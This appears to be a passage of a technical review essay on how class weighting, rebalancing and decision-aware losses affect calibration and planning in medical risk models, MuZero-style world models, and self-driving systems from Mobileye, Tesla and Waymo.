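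The explanation uses a simplified linear model in which the time needed to learn a distinction is proportional to 1/σ, where σ measures how much of the pattern in the labels the distinction accounts for. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, σ is √R times as large for a distinction between two common classes as for one between two rare classes. With R = 10, the model learns the distinction between common classes about 3.2 times as fast. Weighting each example by one over the square root of its class's frequency removes this difference in speed. The weighted and unweighted models still eventually reach the same solution.

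Faster learning of rare classes doesn't guarantee a better network at the best stopping point. When Autor and colleagues weighted the X-ray classes by rarity, applying the weights after training still gave a 4% lower loss than applying them during training.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that practitioners often make class weights less extreme by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, which they tune by trial and error. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe the same remedy for weights that correct for a difference between the training population and the population of interest, because the exact weights are unstable in small samples. A power of 0.5 reduces a weight of 99 to about 10, which may train a better network but no longer represents anyone's judgment of how bad a missed case is.

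### Rebalanced data in medicine

Medical researchers often change the data instead of the loss. They may discard cases without the disease (undersampling), copy cases with it (oversampling), or create artificial cases that lie between real ones (SMOTE). They usually do this because the disease is rare, but it affects the reported probabilities much as outcome weighting does.

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) applied all three methods to a model of ovarian cancer. Of the 2,695 women in the training data, 518 had a malignant tumour, so balancing the two groups should multiply the predicted odds by 2,177/518, or 4.2. The calibration intercept is the logarithm of the factor that would correct the predicted odds. Multiplying the odds by 4.2 should give an intercept of −1.44, and the rebalanced models had intercepts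 between −1.32 and −1.50. Without rebalancing, the intercept was about 0.05.

The rebalanced models were no better at distinguishing patients with cancer from those without it. The AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, was 0.79 to 0.80 for every method. With a cutoff of 0.5, the original model found only about 30% of the cancers, the sort of result that leads people to rebalance. But moving the cutoff to 0.19, the proportion of patients in the training data who had cancer, worked about as well as rebalancing, and both approaches found 69% to 75% of the cancers. Doctors who took the rebalanced models' probabilities at face value and used a threshold of 30% or higher to decide when to operate would have done worse than if they had operated on nobody.

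In simulations, van den Goorbergh and colleagues could almost always remove the overestimation by multiplying every patient's odds by one factor. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the simulations to six algorithms, including random forests. In all 18 scenarios, models trained without rebalancing were calibrated at least as well as the rebalanced ones. A single factor can't fix an error that differs between low-risk and high-risk patients, and the correction did not always repair the rebalanced models.

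*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest test on real patients, with ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 people. Rebalancing typically raised the squared loss by 0.029 to 0.080. For one model of survival after sepsis, the AUC was 0.70 with or without rebalancing, while the squared loss rose from 0.067 to about 0.225. Oversampling, the method closest to weighting, changed the AUC by a median of only −0.002. So on tasks with two outcomes, rebalancing seems to distort models' predicted probabilities far more than it changes what the models learn. These results fit the small effects that Caplin and colleagues found for pneumonia alone, and give little support to the idea that weighting seriously damages learning in such tasks.

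Distorted outputs can appear in serious applications, such as predicting suicide. The systematic review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* describes a model trained with a weight of 124/125 for people who died by suicide and 1/125 for those who didn't. Under the formula, a person whose true risk is 1 in 125 gets an output of 0.5. Because the weights are known, a reader could convert the outputs back. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* proposes a similar correction for models trained on balanced data and reports very poor calibration in models without it, including models built on data from a large stroke trial.

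### Where weighting helps

*Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), the clearest recent counterexample, compared ordinary cross-entropy with losses designed for rare classes. The best of these losses improved a score that counts all classes equally, by 9.9% on one dataset and 0.9% on another. The two datasets were similarly imbalanced, but the first had fewer examples of its rare classes. Across 19 rare classes, the gain tended to be larger where examples were fewer (correlation −0.77). This calculation left out four classes that the model could hardly identify even with the best loss.

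Whether weighting helps also depends on how far apart the classes are. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses networks in which engineers retrain only the last layer, and measures the error rate on whichever class does worse. Weighting helps a great deal when the classes are mildly separated, but an unweighted model does better when they are far apart.

Neither result shows whether the weights should be applied during training. The pneumonia control already gives reason to expect a gain over an unadjusted model, since raw probabilities give the wrong decisions for rare classes. The fair comparison is with a model trained without weights whose outputs are adjusted afterwards. These adjustments are also improving. The usual one adds a fixed amount to each class's score, which is equivalent to multiplying its probability by a weight. *Beyond Logit Adjustment* (2026) learns these amounts from data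 and adds a term for pairs of competing classes, without retraining the model.

An improvement in AUC would make a stronger case for rebalancing, because moving a cutoff leaves the AUC unchanged. Andersen and colleagues found that undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 in a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. With 3.7 million measurements, the forest still had enough data after losing most of the common cases, and the researchers suggest that it then split the data in more useful ways. But the squared loss rose from 0.016 to 0.118, and a measure of how well the forest picks out the rare cases fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

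### What correction afterwards can repair

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, extend the split between calibration loss, which recalibration can remove, and refinement loss, which it can't, to the cost of decisions. Write c(p) for the share of cases with output p in which the event happens, τ for the decision threshold, and K for the combined cost of one false alarm and one miss. If acting on p leads to a different decision from acting on c(p), the avoidable loss per case is

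K |c(p) − τ|.

Suppose a hospital with a treatment threshold of 0.01 doesn't know that its model was trained with 99-to-1 weights. A patient with a 0.5% risk gets an output of 0.33, so the hospital treats a patient it should have sent home. With K = 100, the mistake adds 100 × |0.005 − 0.01| = 0.5 to the expected loss. Recalibrating the outputs or comparing them with 0.5 instead of 0.01 would prevent this. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that moving the threshold works as well as recalibration if the event rate never falls as the output rises.

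Grouping regret, the counterpart of refinement loss, arises when a model gives the same output to cases with different risks. Model A from the earlier example is already calibrated, so recalibrating it would not help, yet it costs the hospital 0.70 more per patient than Model B. If Model B's probabilities are the true ones, that entire difference is grouping regret.

In practice nobody knows each patient's true risk, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate how much risks vary among cases with the same output by grouping those cases by their features and comparing event rates. They then calculate lower and upper limits on the loss this variation could cause. The lower limit can be far below the actual loss when one kind of error is much worse than the other. When the average risk c is above the threshold τ, the lower limit stays at zero until the variance exceeds (1 − c)(c − τ). For Model A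 that is 0.0098, while the actual variance is 0.0014, so the lower limit is zero even though the hospital loses 0.70 per patient.

The same division could show how much of the weighted X-ray networks' extra loss came from miscalibration and how much from distinctions they never learned. In experiments with text classifiers, it identified the cases in which further training would improve decisions more than recalibration alone. Multicalibration, the method behind omniprediction, took less computation than further training and reduced regret more than ordinary recalibration. It uses patients' features again, so it can separate patients whom the model had grouped together, but a hospital that has kept only the model's outputs can't apply it.

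## Experiments with agents that plan from a learned model

A robot or game-playing program acts many times, and each action affects what happens next, whereas a hospital acts once on its classifier's single prediction for each patient. The robot or program may use a world model to predict where different series of actions would lead, and a planner to choose the series with the best predicted result. Engineers can train the world model for accuracy alone, or at least partly for how well its predictions help the planner choose actions.

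### Models that only need the right values

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, such as points in a game. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the value of a state is the total reward it can expect from there under a given policy. A planner can compare actions using the rewards along the way and the value of the state at the end, without any other information about that state.

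A world model is value equivalent to the real environment if it gives the planner the same answers. For a one-step plan, the planner calculates

r + γ E[V(next state)],

where r is the expected reward, V assigns a value to each state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The model has to match the environment for every policy and every V in some chosen set.

Suppose an action has a 30% chance of leading to a state worth 10, and otherwise leads to a state worth 0. A model is value equivalent here if the next state it predicts is worth 3 on average. A model that always predicts an imaginary state worth 3 meets this condition, although that state never occurs. If the game's designers later change the rewards so that the second state is the valuable one, nothing in the model determines what the imaginary state is now worth. Requiring value equivalence for a larger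 set of policies and value functions forces the model to capture more of the real environment.

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi and plays Atari video games. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes its three parts. One turns the board or screen into an internal state. Another takes an internal state and an action, and outputs a reward and the next internal state. The third outputs a value and a probability for each move. During training, MuZero runs its model for several steps along a recorded game, and the loss compares the outputs with the rewards received, the moves its search preferred, and an estimate of value based on later rewards. The loss does not measure whether the internal state matches the next board. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves that, under a modest smoothness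 assumption, minimising a variant of the loss also minimises a measure of value equivalence, but only for the policy that played the recorded games.

### A loss that can prefer the wrong model

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues show in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) that losses like MuZero's can fail when the model's predictions are sampled at random. These losses square the difference between the values of one next state sampled from the model and one real next state from the data.

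In the example above, let p be the probability that the model predicts the state worth 10. When it does, the real state is worth 0 in 70% of cases, so the average loss is 0.7 × 100 = 70. When the model predicts the state worth 0, the average loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30. Overall, the average is

70p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 40p.

The training loss is lowest when p, the model's predicted probability of the valuable state, is 0. Training therefore pushes the prediction to 0, and the planner computes a value of 0 for the action instead of 3. Absolute error has the same flaw, since a forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of rain gets a better expected score by reporting 0%.

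The general reason is that the average loss contains both the squared error in the expected value, which training should reduce, and the variance of the model's own predictions. A model can therefore lower the loss by becoming less random than the world. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by estimating the variance from at least two sampled predictions and subtracting it from the loss. In the example, the variance is 100p(1 − p), and subtracting it leaves (10p − 3)² + 21, which is lowest at the correct p of 0.3.

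Voelcker and colleagues call the original losses "uncalibrated", meaning that minimising them can select a wrong function. This is different from the calibration of probabilities.

MuZero's loss also trains the value function, and a random model can disrupt this training even if its probabilities are perfect. Whether the model draws the state worth 10 or the state worth 0, training compares that state's value with the outcome of a separate real step, which is worth 3 on average. With no other training, both states would end up with a value of 3, and the planner couldn't tell which was better. *λ-models* (2023) had already proved that this kind of value learning need not reach the right answer, even under favourable assumptions. Subtracting the variance corrects the average but not the value of each state, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the model with the corrected loss and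 the value function with a standard method that compares each state with its own successor.

The original MuZero avoids both problems because its model is deterministic, so its predictions have no variance. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that, under certain continuity conditions, some deterministic model can give the right expected value one step ahead even in a random world. Such a model predicts something like the imaginary state worth 3, which gives the planner the right value even though the prediction is wrong about what will happen.

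To test the correction, Voelcker and colleagues generated small random environments and limited how much of each the model could represent. They also trained a belief-first model to match the probabilities of the next state. The corrected value-aware loss reliably gave the lowest error in predicted values, except in almost deterministic environments. This fits the argument that a limited model should use its capacity for what affects decisions.

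In harder tests with simulated humanoid and dog bodies, correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved control of the humanoid but made less difference for the dog. On the humanoid tasks, the value-aware loss alone achieved almost nothing. The agents also needed a loss that trained the model to predict its own encoding of the next state, regardless of that state's value.

### Policies the model was not trained on

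A planner is most useful when it finds something better than the agent's usual actions, so its model has to be accurate about actions the agent rarely takes. To test this, He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards those actions earned.

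The predictions were almost exact for one or two steps of the agent's own policy, but the error grew with every further step. He and colleagues then tested the model on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors about the better policies that the same agents learned later.

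This limits what planning can discover. MuZero's search normally favours moves that its policy network already rates highly. When He and colleagues made the search treat all moves alike, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much worse than the same search with the game's real rules. The policy network therefore saves time and also keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate.

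These results show that training on a value-equivalence loss doesn't ensure a value-equivalent model. The choice of loss may not have caused the failure, though, since any model is likely to be worse on actions that are rare in its data, and He and colleagues had no belief-first model for comparison. They suspect that such a model would generalise better when data are scarce, because a whole image gives it more information to learn from at each step than a few numbers do.

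### Forecasts that matter to the driver

In a conventional self-driving system, one part finds nearby objects (perception), another forecasts their movements (prediction), and a third chooses the car's path (planning). The usual prediction loss weights all pedestrians equally, so a poor forecast for someone behind the car counts as much as one for someone in front.

McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, weight each pedestrian's forecast by how much it could change what the car does. They run the car's controller on a recorded scene, giving it everyone's real future path. Then they replace only one pedestrian's path with a path sampled from the predictor and run the controller again. They repeat this ten times and use the largest change in the controls as the weight. The controller can be ordinary software, because the method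 only needs its outputs.

They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car had to travel 200 metres along a road while pedestrians wandered on the pavements and sometimes crossed. The predictor forecast the next three seconds, and the controller slowed the car if the forecast put someone in its way. The next table gives results from 100 runs for each predictor. Forecast error is the average distance between predicted and real paths, and control error is how far the controls differed from those the controller would have produced from the real paths.

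| Loss used to train the predictor | Collisions | Forecast error (m) | Control error | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 11 | 2.09 | 0.59 | 9.97 |
| Weighted by largest change in controls | 1 | 2.14 | 0.55 | 9.46 |
| Weighted by average change in controls | 7 | 2.29 | 0.58 | 8.86 |
| Weighted by controller's sensitivity to small changes | 4 | 1.98 | 0.60 | 9.53 |
| Control error alone | 14 | 3.48 | 0.63 | 10.45 |
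| No training: simulator's true probabilities | 2 | 1.58 | 0.51 | 10.54 |

Weighting by the largest change cut collisions from 11 to 1 and raised the forecast error by only five centimetres. Training on control error alone did worst, with 14 collisions and by far the least accurate forecasts. The successful versions all kept a measure of forecast accuracy but changed its weights. Safer driving didn't require worse forecasts, since weighting by sensitivity both reduced collisions and improved accuracy. A car with access to the simulator's true probabilities had two collisions, which suggests that accurate beliefs would have worked about as well for this controller as the best weights.

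These weights can distort probabilities because they depend partly on what the pedestrian did. Suppose a pedestrian crosses in 10% of similar scenes, and the controller either brakes or doesn't. If the pedestrian crossed, most sampled paths lead to a different decision from the real one, so the average change is large. If the pedestrian didn't cross, few sampled paths change the decision, so the average change is small. This is a form of outcome weighting, and the predictor would settle on a 25% chance of crossing. If the weight is instead the largest of ten changes, a single sampled crossing gives a non-crossing scene full weight, and the forecast settles at about 13%. In the experiment, the car with average-change weights was also the slowest, which is consistent with its forecasts exaggerating the danger.

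Some exaggeration may have helped in this test, because McAllister and colleagues made pedestrians more likely to cross than they had been in training. They also tried weights that depend only on what the car has already seen. To get these weights, they trained a network to imitate the car and measured the network's attention to each pedestrian. This kind of input weighting shouldn't distort the forecasts, but it reduced collisions only from 11 to 9, a difference that could be due to chance.

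### Judging perception by the plan

Researchers can also use the planner to evaluate perception without changing how the system is trained. One metric, planning KL-divergence (PKL), measures how much the planned paths change when the planner receives the perceived objects instead of the real ones. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that a large change in the plan may do little harm while a small one does a lot. For example, a car may make a long, safe detour around a traffic cone that isn't there, or swerve slightly and hit a cone whose position it misjudged.

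Their alternative is based on the expected utilities that the planner compares. They divide any perception error into a planning-critical part, which changes the difference in expected utility between two actions, and a planning-invariant part, which does not.

In their example, a car two metres wide drives down the middle of a road six metres wide. A cone stands two to three metres left of centre, where the car would miss it, but the car perceives it as within a metre left of centre, in its path. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the car hits the cone and 0 otherwise, and braking hard always has a utility of −5. Driving on is better than braking by 5 given the cone's real position, but worse by 5 given the perceived one, so the error changes the comparison by 10 and makes the car brake.

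To find the critical part, Li and Yang treat the error as a vector and project it onto the direction that separates the two actions. If f(x) is the perceived probability density for the cone's position minus the true one, and g(x) is the utility of driving on minus that of braking, the critical share is

(∫ f g dx)² / (∫ f² dx · ∫ g² dx).

Here f is 1 at the cone's perceived position and −1 at its actual position, so ∫ f² dx = 2. The utility difference is always 5 or −5, so ∫ g² dx = 25 × 6 = 150. The share of the error that affects the choice is therefore 10²/(2 × 150), or one third.

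If perception had only confused the left half of the car's path with the right half, the whole error would have been planning-invariant, since the car should brake either way. But a car that could also steer around the cone would need to know which side the cone was on, so a perception error that is harmless for one planner may be critical for another.

Li and Yang also compared two cars travelling at 14 metres per second. One braked gently for comfort and needed about 30 metres to stop, while the other braked harder and needed about 20. For the gentle car, the worst obstacle to fail to detect was one 30 metres ahead, because the car could just have avoided it. The car would have hit anything closer even if it had detected the obstacle. PKL and a metric based on distance both rated failures to detect closer obstacles as worse.

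The choice of metric could also change which model a company deploys. Over 15 rounds of training an object detector, a standard accuracy score tended to keep rising, but neither planner-based score improved much after the seventh. Human drivers compared 258 pairs of scenes in which the metrics ranked the errors differently. They agreed with Li and Yang's metric over the standard accuracy score 82% of the time, and over PKL 61% of the time. Since planner-based scores depend on the planner, Li and Yang warn against comparing scores from different planners.

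### Does ForeDrive have a worse world model?

In *ForeDrive* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a driving system that forecasts less accurately seems to drive better. The system has an encoder that turns the view from a front camera into numbers, a predictor that forecasts those numbers one to four seconds ahead, and a planner that uses the current numbers and the forecasts to choose a path. It learns by imitating human drivers. Wang and colleagues compared four ways of training it on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. The driving score, out of 100, combines safety, progress, comfort and staying on the road.

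| Training method | Error in forecast of encoded image | Cosine similarity to target | Error in forecast of car's own status | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and predictor trained first, then frozen | 5.93 | 0.843 | 0.604 | 87.9 |
| All parts together, planning error kept out of encoder | 6.07 | 0.838 | 0.599 | 88.6 |
| All parts together, planner receives no forecasts | 7.44 | 0.769 | 0.536 | 89.6 |
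| All parts together, planner receives forecasts | 7.64 | 0.759 | 0.531 | 89.9 |

Letting the planning error reach the encoder raised the image forecast error from 6.07 to 7.64 and the driving score from 88.6 to 89.9. The two forecast errors measure different things, so the increase doesn't show that the world model got worse. The predictor's target is the future image as encoded by a slowly updated copy of the same encoder, so when planning changes the encoder, it also changes the target. The new encodings may be harder to forecast because they contain more about moving traffic, or for reasons unrelated to driving. Cosine similarity also fell, which rules out a mere change of scale, but it is measured against the same changing target.

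The forecast of the car's own status is scored against a fixed target: its recorded speed, acceleration and navigation command. The forecast error, the only measure in the table that stays the same across all four methods, fell from 0.599 to 0.531. This measure is too narrow to show that the whole world model improved, because the car's future motion is closely tied to the route that the planner learns to imitate. A better test would freeze each version of the model and measure how well a small added network could recover fixed facts, such as the future positions of other cars.

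Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind by predicting the human driver's route from different inputs. The average error was 1.55 with ForeDrive's forecasts, 1.83 with forecasts from a version that matched its image targets more closely, and 2.10 with the encoded images of the real future. ForeDrive's forecasts thus predicted the route better than the encoded future did, which suggests that they contain part of a plan as well as a prediction of the scene.

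Most of the rise in the driving score doesn't depend on forecasts, since the version whose planner received none still scored 89.6. Planning error probably helps mainly by training the encoder to pick out what matters in the current image.

Planning error does not directly train the predictor in any of the four versions. Wang and colleagues tested the alternative separately, in a slightly simpler system. When planning error could also change the predictor, the driving score fell from 89.6 to 89.2, while the accuracy of the forecasts stayed about the same. In this system, it helped to let the driving objective shape the car's perception, but not its forecasts.

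Accurate forecasts still improved planning. In another version of the system, replacing the forecasts with zeros lowered the score from 89.4 to 88.0, and replacing them with forecasts from a different scene lowered it to 87.0. Plans made with the wrong forecasts came closer to collisions, while plans made without forecasts were more cautious and made less progress.

### Training for both accuracy and driving

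In other experiments, accurate prediction and good planning did not conflict. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function*, trained one predictor separately from the planner and another together with it, using recorded drives from Waymo. Joint training reduced the average forecast error from 0.766 to 0.740 metres and collisions in 100 simulated scenes from 7 to 5.

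The training loss rewarded both accurate forecasts and human-like driving, and the planner did best when the two were balanced. Giving forecast accuracy five times the weight reduced the forecast error slightly, to 0.733 metres, but raised the planning error from 1.58 to 1.84 metres. Cutting the weight to a fifth of its original value made the forecasts much worse, with an error of 1.24 metres, and also raised the planning error, to 1.64 metres.

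Joint training also produced a forecast that was wrong but useful. In one scene, the predictor forecast that a cyclist would move in front of the car, and the car slowed down as a human driver would. The cyclist never did. Huang and colleagues compare such forecasts to a driver's beliefs rather than an exact picture of the traffic. Their planner receives only the most likely future, so it can't guard against a cyclist with, say, a 20% chance of cutting in. The predictor can make the car cautious only by forecasting the danger as the most likely outcome. A planner that weighed several futures by their probability and how bad each would be could slow down without the false forecast.

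Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021) report in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* that learning from planning error alone is also slow and difficult in practice. They point out that a human driver's route covers only a small part of the space around the car, so it gives the network little to learn from. Adding a loss for detecting vehicles and forecasting their movements made learning much faster, and the combined system did better at both tasks than recent networks designed for them.

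The results that Yin, Kan and Watzenig (2025) report in *MAP* seem to suggest the opposite. They blocked the output of one module at a time in UniV2X, an existing driving system. The table gives averages over three time horizons, and route error is the distance from the human driver's path.

| System | Route error (m) | Collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.46 | 0.34% | 0.74% |
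| Without object tracking | 3.43 | 0.74% | 0.89% |
| Without map segmentation | 3.46 | 0.44% | 0.74% |
| Without motion forecasts | 3.43 | 0.74% | 0.94% |

Yin and colleagues describe the loss of performance as marginal, which is true of route error, but the collision rate more than doubled without tracking or motion forecasts. That increase reflects only a few collisions. The published rates move in steps of about 0.15 percentage points, which suggests about 675 test cases, so collisions at the longest horizon rose from about four to seven or eight. The experiment also can't show that training on objects was unnecessary, because blocking a module's output doesn't undo the effect of its training on the parts of the network that the modules share.

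Yin and colleagues' own system, which drops tracking, motion forecasting and another perception module, shows the same pattern. On the validation set, it reduced the route error from 3.46 to 2.48 metres, but the collision rate rose from 0.34% to 0.94%. They think the missing modules are the main cause of the increase.

### What benchmark scores can show

Many of these scores come from open-loop tests, which compare a planned route with the one a human drove, without the system's actions affecting what happens next. Huang and colleagues show that such scores can be misleading. A network that imitated drivers and also forecast traffic had the smallest open-loop error of all their systems, but when it drove in simulation, it finished none of the 100 scenes, colliding in 42 and leaving the route in 58. Small mistakes had taken it into situations that human drivers rarely enter, so its training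 data contained few examples of how to recover.

Open-loop tests can also understate the value of good predictions. When Huang and colleagues replaced their trained predictor with a simple rule that everyone keeps their current speed and turning rate, the open-loop planning error rose only from 1.58 to 1.81 metres, but the share of failed scenes in simulated driving rose from 5% to 19%.

Even the simulated drives were only partly realistic, because the other vehicles followed their recorded paths and never reacted to the car. NAVSIM has the same limitation and scores a single four-second plan, so ForeDrive never had to recover from its own mistakes. Its gain of 1.3 points is well above the variation of about 0.1 that Wang and colleagues found when they retrained the full system, but it shows an improvement only on this test. ForeDrive also did well on recordings from another dataset, nuScenes,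 without further training, although that test was also open-loop.

None of the driving experiments trained a predictor for one planner and then used it with another that had different priorities. Researchers could do this by training a predictor with a planner that brakes gently, using it with a planner that brakes hard, and comparing the results with those of a belief-first predictor used with both planners.

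## Self-driving companies: modular and end-to-end systems on the road

A conventional self-driving system is called modular because it has separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) adds sensing before these modules and control after them. Control makes the car follow the chosen path. The planner often chooses that path with a cost function, a formula that scores each possible path for risk, lost time and discomfort. If the modules before the planner are designed only for accuracy, the system is belief-first.

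Even so, some value judgments enter before the planner. Engineers who design a perception system to report vehicles and people but not puddles have judged that puddles rarely matter. If they set it to report a pedestrian only when the probability is above 0.5, they have also judged how bad it is to miss a pedestrian compared with raising a false alarm. Kapse notes that a typical object detector passes on only a box and a label, which leaves out context that the planner might have used.

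The alternative is a single network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. ALVINN, a 1989 network with 29 hidden units, steered a vehicle this way using a camera and a laser range finder. Such networks learn by imitating human drivers, by reinforcement learning, or both. The value judgments come from the drivers and the engineers who select the recordings in imitation learning, and from the rewards and penalties in reinforcement learning. Either way, the network is trained end to end, so errors in planning can change how it perceives the road.

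### Mobileye's case for separate parts

Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, has argued for keeping facts and values apart. In *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023) defined perception as a "factual description of reality" and left the balance between safety and usefulness to planning. On a residential street lined with parked cars, driving slowly is safer if a child runs out, but driving too slowly holds up everyone else. They wanted this trade-off to be transparent because it affects all road users, and society could then influence it through regulation. They also expected that engineers would struggle to correct one mistake in a single end-to-end network without causing others, and doubted that such a network could become reliable enough. Elon Musk's recent demonstration of Tesla's system had shown about one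 failure an hour.

Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes the company's system as a combination of some end-to-end learning with perception, planning and control modules that separate teams can refine independently. Engineers write the core safety rules into the system instead of having it learn them. The company's *What are some common misconceptions in the AV industry* (February 2026) concedes that end-to-end learning can produce adaptive, human-like driving, but says that the results are hard to interpret, validate or modify.

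Mobileye also has a commercial reason to keep the parts separate. It sells carmakers a product for adjusting driving style, so one brand's cars can merge more assertively than another's. Perception that serves many driving styles has to be accurate for all of them, which is Gans's argument for belief-first training when users differ. But the planner is no longer handwritten. According to the company's *MBLY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, it is trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator that can produce a billion hours of driving overnight.

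More recently, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, have argued that training for average accuracy neglects rare dangers. Their example is a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road. Suppose a car meets this scene once in a million and always gets it wrong, with a loss of 1. If its average loss on everything else is 0.01, correcting the failure lowers the overall average by only 0.01%. They propose minimising the loss on the worst scenario instead:

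max over s of E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from G(s).

Here, s is a scenario someone can name, G(s) is a supply of real and generated examples of it, and ℓ(f(x), y) is the model's loss on one example. An AI agent called Meteor studies the model's failures, proposes a common cause, and searches millions of hours of recordings for similar cases. If the model also does badly on those cases, they become training data.

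This objective puts a value judgment into training, because a scenario's weight no longer depends on how often it occurs. It resembles input weighting, which doesn't distort probabilities if the car could have recognised the scenario beforehand. But one of Meteor's example searches is for people whose clothing hides their shape. Suppose 20% of such shapes on the road are people and the rest are coats and bags, and the added examples make each person count ten times and each coat or bag once. The probability of a person that scores best in training then rises from 20% to 71%. Adding coats and bags in the right proportion would prevent this, and Mobileye also collects examples of harmless things that look like hazards.

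### Tesla's case for a single network

Tesla used to build its system in modules and now trains one large network. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), who leads the company's AI team, says one main reason for the change is that "codifying human values is really difficult". A car approaching an obstacle can brake late to save time or early for comfort, and the right balance varies with speed and circumstances. A car that meets a large puddle can drive through it or cross into an empty oncoming lane. An engineer writing a cost function for this choice would have to put numbers on how unpleasant the puddle is and how risky the other lane is, and that risk depends on how far ahead the car can see. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and believes that robots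 learn human values from human driving data.

The other reason is that the boundary between perception and planning is "very ill-defined". In one of Elluswamy's videos, a Tesla waits for the last of several chickens to cross the road. In another, it backs up and goes around geese that are standing still. A list of birds and their positions would leave out the signs of what each bird was about to do. The perception system could pass probabilities for such details to the planner, but Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, doubts that this works well in practice.

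These reasons support different conclusions. If values are hard to write down, a company can learn from data how the planner should score its options, without training perception on planning errors. The argument about lost information applies to perception itself, though perception could give the planner a richer description of each object without being trained that way.

Human driving is also ambiguous evidence about values. A driver who goes around a puddle may believe it is deep or may just dislike splashing. As with the homeowner betting on a flood, we can't tell which from the choice alone. Drivers also do things that few people would defend, such as speeding past schools. In October 2026, the US road safety regulator opened NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), a file to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis do this. The petitioner supplied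 three videos, and the file lists no crashes. If the allegation is true, the cars may have failed to recognise the school zones, or they may have recognised them and given the limit too little weight. To fix the problem, engineers would need to know which happened.

Elluswamy answers that a single network can have additional outputs. Tesla's can identify vehicles, traffic lights, road edges and the three-dimensional layout of a scene, and it can answer questions in words. These outputs help engineers find errors, such as whether a car that parked too close to another misjudged the distance. But correctly identifying a red light doesn't prove that the car stopped because of it. To test that, engineers could alter the network's internal representation of the light and see whether the car still stopped.

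### Waymo's combination

Waymo combines end-to-end training with separate components. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes three of them. The first combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) to locate objects quickly. The second, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an open lane. The third uses the results from both to predict what other road users will do and propose paths for the car.

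During training, errors in the final output pass back through all three components. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov stresses that "end-to-end" refers to training, not architecture. The components exchange learned lists of numbers, which can carry details that no engineer thought to name, but they also label objects, attributes and road elements in a form people can check. If engineers know what was in a scene, they can test whether the perception component found it, even though planning errors helped to train that component.

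| Company | Do planning errors train perception? | Outputs that people can check | Additional safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye | Mostly separate, with some end-to-end learning | Perception's description of the road | Written safety rules |
| Tesla | Yes | Objects, lights, road edges, 3D layout, answers in words | Two copies of the network check each other |
| Waymo | Yes | Objects, attributes, road elements | Separate layer checks each path |

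The usual contrast between modular and end-to-end companies therefore confuses what parts a system has with how it is trained. In slides from 2024, Mobileye classed itself and Waymo as "compound" systems and Tesla as end-to-end. That is a reasonable description of the parts, but Waymo's training is closer to Tesla's.

End-to-end training doesn't have to make the checkable outputs less accurate if engineers also train those outputs on labelled recordings with a strictly proper loss. But a network with limited capacity may have to trade some accuracy for better driving. Waymo's posts and Elluswamy's talks don't report how well calibrated the outputs are, so outsiders can't tell how much accuracy the companies give up, if any.

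Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, gives more detail on the separate layer, which checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. The layer isn't just a list of rules, since it is itself an AI system and uses reinforcement learning. The December post also says that the objects and road elements the main model outputs help validate the car's driving. If that output omits a pedestrian, this check might miss the pedestrian too.

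Waymo builds some of its value judgments into its "Critic", a model that flags dangerous, illegal, uncomfortable or needlessly slow driving. The Critic's assessments help train the driving model in simulation, so changing how it balances comfort and progress could eventually change what the perception component learns.

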